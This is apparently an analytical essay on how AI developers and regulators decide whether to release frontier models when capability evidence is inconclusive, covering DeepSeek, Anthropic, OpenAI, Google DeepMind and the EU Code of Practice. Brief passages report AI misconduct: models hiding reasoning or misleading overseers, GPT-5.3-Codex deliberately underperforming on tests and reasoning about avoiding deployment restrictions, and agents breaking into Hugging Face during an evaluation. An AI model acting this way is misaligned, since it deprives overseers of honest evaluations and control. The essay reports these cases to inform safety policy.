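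The policy assesses downloadable weights separately from access through DeepSeek's website and its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses the model. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek has to test any model whose weights it may publish without the safeguards that protect its own service, since users would run it without them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that each model gets a separate tier in each risk area:

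| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and an analysis, recorded internally, showing a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

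For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

The L3 rule reverses the burden of proof by having DeepSeek keep the weights private unless its analysis shows enough distance from the red lines, so an inconclusive analysis should mean no release. DeepSeek applies this demanding standard only to irreversible releases of its most capable models, which is roughly the policy that follows from the worked example.

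The tiers compare a model with other models, so they are an imperfect guide to danger. A model at the frontier in December could drop to L2 by the summer because a rival had released something stronger, even though the older model was no safer than before. DeepSeek could defend this as a deliberate delay that gives defenders months to work with models of that strength. That defence is reasonable for software flaws that people can patch in that time, but weaker for biological weapons, because several months may not be enough to prepare.

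L1 has a similar weakness. If the strongest open-weight model is already dangerous, a slightly weaker one still passes the ordinary assessment, and each new strongest model raises the capability level below which other developers can release theirs. The extra harm from any single L1 release may well be small, but a mistaken L2 or L3 release would loosen the standard for every developer that followed the same rule.

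Testing errors can also distort comparisons between models. If DeepSeek's testers fail to draw out their own model's full ability, they may place it a tier too low. They may also underestimate a rival's closed model if they can test it only with its filters on, but that error would put DeepSeek's model in a higher tier and make the company more careful.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. DeepSeek does not share its record of the safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the ethics committee as a group of at least seven people from departments including management, security, law and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. The Bulgarian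 article also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### Staged access and internal use

A developer can keep the weights and offer access in stages, first to a few vetted users and then more widely, instead of publishing the weights or shelving the model. This produces evidence from real use and lets the developer withdraw access later. Suppose a limited service would hold the harm from a dangerous model to 200, as in the worked example. It would be worth more than testing first if it delivered about 51 of the 80 units of benefit, even without counting the option of wider release later.

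The harm stays at 200 only if the developer notices misuse quickly and cutting off access ends the harm. A user who has obtained instructions for a pathogen keeps them after losing the account, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have been stolen. If such cases raised the harm above 486, testing first would again be better than immediate release. A developer should therefore not treat a release as reversible just because it can turn off the server.

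Staff at two leading developers doubt that keeping a model inside the company is safe, though it seems to be the most cautious choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who warned that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given their overseers misleading explanations. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The employees' accounts are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's remark is easier to rely on because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

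The remark also shows that the worked example values never releasing at 0 only because it assumes the model sits unused. Suppose the company instead uses the model on its own code and research, where a dangerous model would do 400 units of harm before anyone noticed. The expected harm is then 20 units, so never releasing is as bad as releasing immediately, unless internal use also brings some benefit. Testing carries some of this risk too, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

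If a model can do harm as soon as it exists, the developer may have to be cautious before training it. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. The delay sets the company back about two months, and it can still train the model afterwards. The delay has option value only if the safeguards improve in that time.

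### Caution has risks of its own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, fails because it forbids everything. A government that requires long drug trials protects patients from harmful drugs but also deprives them of good ones, so the principle forbids approving a drug either early or late. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear vivid dangers and losses from a change more than missing benefits they would never know about.

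People may fear, for instance, that someone will use a biology model to make a weapon, and overlook that a vaccine would arrive later without the model. But the argument gives no reason to think the two risks are equal. The calculation in the worked example includes both, and testing first is still the better choice.

Sunstein accepts the weaker versions of the precautionary principle. In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he endorsed paying something to preserve options when a loss would be permanent. He objects to rules that consider the risks of acting but ignore the risks of not acting. Two philosophers have proposed restricted versions of the principle meant to avoid this problem.

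Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, the developer in the irreversible example would never release. The worst outcome of releasing now is 80 − 2,000 = −1,920, and the worst outcome of testing first is −1,930, because a dangerous model can pass the test. By never releasing, the developer would give up an expected gain of 40.6 units.

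Gardiner would apply the rule only under conditions taken from John Rawls. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The running example fails the first condition as long as people trust the 5%. If that number were a guess and the truth could as easily be 0.1% or 50%, the condition would hold. The condition about gains would then be the hardest to satisfy. A developer might satisfy it for a model only slightly better than existing ones, but not for one that could greatly speed up the search for new medicines.

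Gardiner's version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection by applying to few cases. It is little help with an ordinary release, where people have rough probabilities and care a lot about the benefits.

Daniel Steel's version, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), applies more widely. Steel requires a precaution to be proportionate, meaning both *consistent* and *efficient*. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also forbid it. Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights because there is a scientifically plausible path from publishing them to mass deaths. It must then check whether there is an equally plausible path from withholding them to mass deaths. If there is, the rule forbids both courses, and the developer needs a different precaution or a rule that requires more evidence. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent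 precautions.

For most chatbots, withholding the weights would pass the consistency test, because researchers can still use the model through the developer's service. Withholding might fail the test if the model were the only one able to design treatments during an epidemic and the laboratories that needed it could not use it without the weights. The developer could then give those laboratories the weights under supervision, which would avoid most of the harm of withholding them without making them public. Sunstein's objection does not apply to Steel's version, because Steel counts the risks on both sides. People can still disagree about what makes a path to harm plausible, and a company that wants to release a model could set the standard of evidence so high that no danger qualifies.

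### Very small chances of very large harm

Expected values also have a weakness when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model is dangerous, and that the harm would be a billion units. The expected harm is 1,000, far more than the benefit of 80. A clean result on the running example's test would reduce it only to about 220, so the developer still could not release the model. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the expected harm would be 10 and the developer should release at once. No evaluation can tell these two probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on a guess.

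Anyone can also invent an enormous harm from withholding a model, such as an equally large catastrophe that the model might have prevented. Neil Manson made this criticism of precautionary arguments in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), comparing them to Pascal's wager, in which the chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration.

Gardiner requires realistic outcomes and Steel requires plausible evidence, so both exclude harms that someone has merely imagined, as the *Pfizer* court excluded conjecture. Neither requirement helps a developer decide what to do about a harm that has a credible path but a tiny, unknown probability. The developer can at least calculate the result of each choice for the whole range of probabilities that informed people consider reasonable, rather than for a single number, and look for a choice that does tolerably well across the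 range. Staged access will often be such a choice, because it limits the largest losses without giving up all the benefit.

### Defenders and rivals

Delay may also weaken defenders. Security teams can use a model to find flaws before attackers do, and with open weights they can run it on confidential code without sending the code to another company. DeepSeek claims that open weights strengthen society's defences, according to Yicai Global. In the worked example, harm to defenders during the delay lowers the benefit of releasing after the test. If the test is good, that benefit could fall from 70 to about 23 before testing first became worse than never releasing the model, so a short delay would have to harm defenders a lot to be a mistake. With the weaker test, the benefit could fall only to about 68.

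A developer can reduce the damage by giving defenders access first. This works best where defenders can act on what they find within weeks, as they often can with software. It works less well for small organisations and individuals, such as a local hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, because they are the least likely to be on a list of vetted users.

A developer that waits may prevent very little harm if another company is about to publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a chance r that a rival will cause the same 2,000 units of harm whatever the developer does. If the developer's own model is dangerous, releasing it then adds an average of 2,000 × (1 − r) units of harm. Once r exceeds about 76%, this falls below the tipping point of 486, and releasing immediately looks better than testing. Anthropic uses related reasoning to make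 some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

But a rival's model that did the same harm would probably also bring many of the same benefits. If the developer reduces the harm and the benefits by the same proportion, testing first remains the best choice however large r is. By waiting, the developer mainly loses customers and influence, which matter to the company and may matter to the public if the rival is more reckless. A company that makes this argument should therefore explain what the public would lose if the rival released its model first.

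The estimate of r also depends on what everyone else believes. If every developer expects the others to publish, they may all publish, and each will think it was right. Restraint can spread in the same way, and there were some signs of restraint in late 2026. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Each of these announcements gives rivals a reason to lower their estimate of r, but only if they can find out whether the company did what it announced.

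## How developers have classified models they could not clear

Outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's published reasons to learn how it decided whether to hold back a model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several such decisions, mostly in *system cards*, the test reports that accompany a new model. In each case, the company had to classify the model before it knew whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

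### Two defaults

A developer that practises precautionary classification adds safeguards unless it has ruled a threshold out. Under the opposite default, a developer adds them only once it has *ruled in* the threshold, by showing that the model reached it. The two defaults lead to different decisions only when it is unclear whether the model has reached the threshold.

A developer's promise to act unless danger is "ruled out" means little until the developer says how low the chance of danger must be. In the running example, the test flags 135 of 1,000 new models, each with about a 30% chance of being dangerous. A developer that acts only when danger is more likely than not would restrict none of them, and would release all 50 dangerous models without extra safeguards. A developer that acts unless the chance of danger is below 2% would restrict the 135 flagged models and release the other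 865, of which 10 are dangerous. With a 1% threshold, it would restrict all 1,000, because even a model that passes the test has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that it had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates this rule to October 2024, when the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from danger. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because there was not yet a scientific basis for setting its size, which left staff to judge what "sufficiently far" meant.

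OpenAI has repeatedly treated models as High without claiming that they were, even though its Preparedness Framework seems to set a rule-in default by requiring safeguards for models that reach a threshold. OpenAI describes treating models this way as its choice, so it could choose differently for the next model.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, having run the same tests on both but classified them differently. It applied the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Opus 4. These are filters and security measures intended for models that could give people with basic technical training significantly more help in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the tools of 2023 could. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the baseline, ASL-2.

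In one trial, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The main published results were:

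| Test | Anthropic's bars | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
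| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | Concern above 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below the bar, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was sensible because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives the internet group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true average were 12%, Opus 4's 63% would be more than a fivefold gain. Sonnet 4's 42% would be a 3.5-fold gain, also over the bar, so the trial alone was not enough to clear Sonnet 4 either.

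The trial also could not have ruled the risk in, because the internet group scored 25% and a fivefold gain would have required an average score of 125%. A developer that relied on this trial and strengthened safeguards only if the risk was ruled in would have left Opus 4 under baseline safeguards, however well the group using the model had scored.

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on each of the virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but a developer that acts unless it can rule out the danger should check whether the score was below the rule-out threshold of 50%.

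Anthropic had other grounds for clearing Sonnet 4. Deloitte's experts found it about as helpful to an attacker as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less helpful than Opus 4. They saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process with Opus 4, though both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The planning trial also supported clearing Sonnet 4, but Anthropic ran it on an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. These results are a fair argument that Sonnet 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged safe, but they do not quite support the statement in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

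The test results were only part of Anthropic's reason for putting stronger safeguards on Opus 4. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to use them on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, partly to get practice with them. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic did not claim to know the model was risky, only that the model was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk. Anthropic said its policy "allows" the decision, but by its own account, the policy required stronger safeguards for any model the company had not shown to be well below the threshold.

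Anthropic said it would keep studying Opus 4 and might lower the ASL-3 safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. In February 2026, it still reported substantial uncertainty about whether models that had approached its thresholds had passed them, and the safeguards had stayed in place (Anthropic, 2026).

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the model as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

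The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, though all of them beat the human baseline. It corrected laboratory protocols better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, the non-profit that later tested Astra, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could cut days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

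OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been on the cusp of High and small improvements add up. This is a good reason, since a developer that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can pass any threshold in steps too small to notice. OpenAI avoided that mistake by comparing the model with the threshold itself, though it still had to guess where the threshold lay.

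The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. OpenAI soon made the precaution routine. In August it treated GPT-5, its next main model, the same way for the same stated reason, and in February 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology. A standing precaution spares the company from arguing about each release, but outsiders can no longer tell from the label whether a particular model is more dangerous than the one before.

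Google DeepMind sets a formal "alert threshold" somewhat below each level of ability that it considers critical, so that it has time to investigate. In August 2025, it reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. An alert threshold gives staff a reason to act early without claiming more than they know, provided that they set it low enough and their tests do not badly underestimate the model's abilities.

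### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI used a more explicit rule for its first High classification in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced ways into a system, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each test. A model that misses any of the three thresholds is probably not High. OpenAI considers reaching all three "necessary but not sufficient" for being High, because none of the tests involved a well-defended target.

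GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had missed the classification because it was not consistent enough. The results for the two models were closer than the different labels suggest:

- In professional-level hacking puzzles, they performed equally well.
- On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can break into web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance.
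- On simulated networks, the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

The network results are the best evidence of a change from earlier models. In one scenario, the model worked out without help that a server was running altered software, found a copy of the software, reverse-engineered it and broke into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key details. In another scenario, the model found a password that the testers had unintentionally exposed in a logging system.

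The security company Irregular found a smaller change. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not classified as High, scored 100%. On Irregular's most realistic test of planning and carrying out an attack in several stages, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing. A developer that required evidence that a model had High capability before classifying it as High could reasonably have left GPT-5.3-Codex unclassified. OpenAI's rule did not allow that, because the model had passed every test that could have ruled out High capability.

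On launch day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the model was the company's first that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI stated in the system card that it could not be certain of this. A reader of the post would think OpenAI had established that the model reached High, when it had applied the classification as a precaution.

In the same document, OpenAI ruled out High for self-improvement because the model did about as well as its predecessors, or slightly worse, on two tests of research and engineering work. But Apollo Research, which also tested the model, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report deliberate underperformance on the self-improvement tests, but a low score is weaker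 evidence of inability when a model is known to underperform deliberately on other tests.

OpenAI did not later announce whether GPT-5.3-Codex had really been High. By August 2026 it was assessing stronger models, and it classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical.

### Astra

OpenAI raised the classification again in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out entirely new attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

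This decision affected work before any release, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. The company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. If it had waited for proof, the riskiest testing would have gone ahead under controls designed for a weaker model.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Besides the benchmark results, it had evidence from experts who had watched Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

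The framework requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that Astra had not yet qualified. OpenAI read its own threshold more cautiously, so even the decision that Astra qualified depended partly on judgement.

OpenAI settled the question about Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic did not settle the one about Opus 4 in nine months. Much of the difference comes from the subject being tested. A hacking test can end in a working attack on real software, which proves the ability, whereas a biological test has to stop at a plan or a harmless substitute. Precautions in cybersecurity may often be needed only until testing gives an answer, which can happen quickly, but in biology they may have to stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

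| Model and date | Main evidence at the time | Rule the company applied | Classification | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Planning score 2.53 times the internet group's; above the rule-in bar on one of two virology tasks | Act unless the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | ASL-3, provisional | Still uncertain in February 2026; safeguards kept |
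| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already on the cusp | Count small gains together; act as a precaution | Treated as High in biology | OpenAI treated later models the same way |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Technical knowledge at the alert threshold | Act on an early warning | Alert threshold reached; critical level undecided | Not settled at release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passed all three canary thresholds | Treat as High if every test that could exclude it fails to | Treated as High in cybersecurity | OpenAI assessed the later GPT-5.6 Sol as High |
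| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Early internal tests and expert opinion | Act because Critical could not be ruled out | Possible Critical | OpenAI judged it Critical on 1 September |

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has also ruled out thresholds, as it did in 2025 with ASL-4 for Opus 4. In biology and chemistry, ASL-4 meant that a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by designing new weapons. Anthropic had fairly direct evidence, reporting that Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on demanding computational biology tasks and could not complete them consistently, even with specialised tools.

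By June 2026 the evidence was much less reassuring. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines the threshold.

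Under the wording Anthropic has used since 26 May 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that limits the development of new weapons. With the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would have to be able to design and deploy a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 from start to finish, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. A model that saved the team a great deal of time but did not replace the specialist would not reach the threshold.

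Mythos 5 would have been hard to clear under the 2025 description, which required only substantial help. Anthropic changed the wording two weeks before publishing the system card and said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. The new wording may well do that, since replacing an expert team's rarest member is a real step beyond helping the team. But the 2026 finding of "not crossed" rules out less than the 2025 finding, which meant that the model failed at the relevant tasks. Under the new wording, a model can give significant help and still be found "not crossed" if that help stops short of replacement. No ethical experiment can directly measure how far short it stops, so a confident answer has to rest on experts' opinions.

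Wrongly deciding that a model has crossed the threshold would also disrupt Anthropic's users less than it once would have. If a model crosses the threshold, the company now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, rather than hold the model back until it can meet a higher standard.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that thresholds would help people agree about risk. It expected that a company whose model crossed a threshold would add safeguards and show its evidence to governments and competitors, who would then act too. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened. Its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show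 that it was high. Slower studies, such as the wet-laboratory trial, had not settled the matter before stronger models came out.

The quick tests stopped being useful because safe models now pass them almost as often as dangerous ones. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass a test, and that the prior chance of a model being dangerous is 5%. A pass raises that chance only to 5.3%. A failure would lower it to 2.6%, but few new models fail. When safe models were much less knowledgeable, most of them failed the same test and could be cleared.

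Anthropic was still able to protect its own users by acting as if the threshold had been crossed, but this precaution did little to persuade anyone else. When a company says it cannot rule out a risk, a government learns that the company is worried but does not get the evidence it would need to impose costs on the whole industry.

### A policy without the pledge

Ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for replacing its policy on 24 February 2026. The second was that governments had shifted their priorities towards competitiveness and growth, while work on safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third was that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards Anthropic had planned for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

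Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer defines a ladder of safety levels for future models. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals. It also removed the promise that many readers had considered central, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

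People disagree about how firm that promise was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version had allowed such an exception only in an extreme emergency. The pledge was therefore never unconditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic is to blame for some of the resulting loss of trust.

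Their more important criticism is that the new policy reverses the default when nobody is sure what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and would lower them only if rivals fell short. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Its remaining commitments to delay a highly capable model apply only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, or "strong evidence" that all the competitors who will have one can make a strong case for their safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

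When Anthropic launched Opus 4, Perrigo noted that the company's policy was voluntary, that Anthropic judged its own compliance, and that people worried such policies might not hold when they mattered most. Williams and Freund add that other companies may cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. They also note that Anthropic dropped a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, along with its promise to make an affirmative case for safety when a model reached that threshold.

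The best defence of the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to find that each model had not quite crossed a higher threshold. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged the company to provide enormously expensive protection or to stop, and the evidence was ambiguous enough that staff could have avoided doing so. Under version 3 they can admit that a risk is high without shutting down the business, and the company has promised to acknowledge significant risks from its models even where rivals' models make its own contribution look small. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that the company would not keep. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

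This defence works only if people can trust the admissions. Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to redact and has to submit to full outside review only in narrow circumstances. A pause is hard to fake because it requires a real sacrifice, whereas a frank paragraph about risk is easy to write and may change nothing. Williams and Freund expect that a report conceding an unacceptable risk would alarm the public much less than a halt would.

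Ambiguous evidence also explains less of the change than Anthropic's account suggests. It is a good reason to stop expecting a test score to settle everything, but the company already had a rule for uncertain cases, which was to apply the stronger safeguards. It followed that rule with Opus 4, and the burden was reasonable. But it could not follow the same rule at the next level while its competitors did not. If the same requirements had bound its competitors, Anthropic could have kept its thresholds despite the uncertainty about them.

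Anthropic can still slow down without the pledge. Since April 2026 its policy has allowed it to pause even when none of the formal conditions applies, and Guancha reported that it postponed pretraining its next models by two months, which suggests it is willing to do so. But outsiders can no longer say in advance when Anthropic should pause, or accuse it of breaking a promise if it does not.

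## What the law requires when the evidence is incomplete

Anthropic could drop its pledge in February 2026 because no law had required it. A developer cannot drop a legal requirement. The European Union and California already have laws for the most capable models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. None of the three sets a test score above which a model is too dangerous to release. The EU requires developers to reduce risks as well as report them, and it lets a regulator take a model off the market. California and New York mostly require developers to publish how they handle risk and to follow what they publish.

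### Europe's duty to reduce possible risks

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the providers of models with *systemic risk*. A provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm need not have happened yet, though the word "reasonably" presumably excludes the kind of conjecture that the court rejected in *Pfizer*.

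Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect their models and infrastructure against attack. An inconclusive test leaves a risk possible, so the provider must still mitigate it, even if nobody has proved the model dangerous. But the article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, or when a provider must hold a model back.

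The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, fills in much of the detail of the EU's AI Act. Providers may sign the Code and rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

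Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. For each of the four, they must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, they may use a different criterion if tiers do not suit it.

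OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out risks that the company cannot measure well, and it dropped persuasion in 2025. Signatories of the Code cannot leave out manipulation or loss of control because they are hard to measure. This probably explains why OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control. Most of those tiers are still exploratory, and a rule that risks must be measurable does not give companies a way to measure them.

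### When a risk is acceptable

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high", and compares the result with its own criteria. It must also keep a safety margin.

The Code lists three kinds of uncertainty that the margin must account for. The model may improve after the assessment, as Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated networks. The assessment may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before. Users may bypass or disable the safeguards. The Code sets no size for the margin. In the running example, a model that passes the test still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and the Code does not determine whether a provider may accept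 that risk.

Signatories will "only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A provider that cannot determine this because its tests are inconclusive cannot proceed, so the burden of proof is on the provider. If it cannot make that determination, or expects that it soon won't be able to, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and then assess the risks again from the beginning before going on.

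A provider can be unsure what a model can do and still judge that releasing it is acceptably safe. Anthropic never established whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons, but it could argue that its filters and security kept the risk low either way. Classifying a model as a precaution in this way fits the Code well. The safeguards have to suit how the provider distributes the model, so the same test result might justify a hosted service with filters but not downloadable weights.

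The weakness is that each provider writes its own criteria, chooses its own margin and applies both to its own model. Two signatories with identical results could reach opposite decisions while both following the Code. The Code does require each provider to justify its criteria in advance, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results.

### What counts as a good enough test

The Code is stricter about the quality of the evidence than about the conclusion. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute) lists large enough samples and measured statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A signatory would fall short of that if it reported a trial like the one in Boston as "no significant difference" without saying how large an effect the trial could have missed.

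Testers also have to elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart thought a failure to find a danger could be informative under a similar condition.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. That does not show a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and other teams tested the model for longer.

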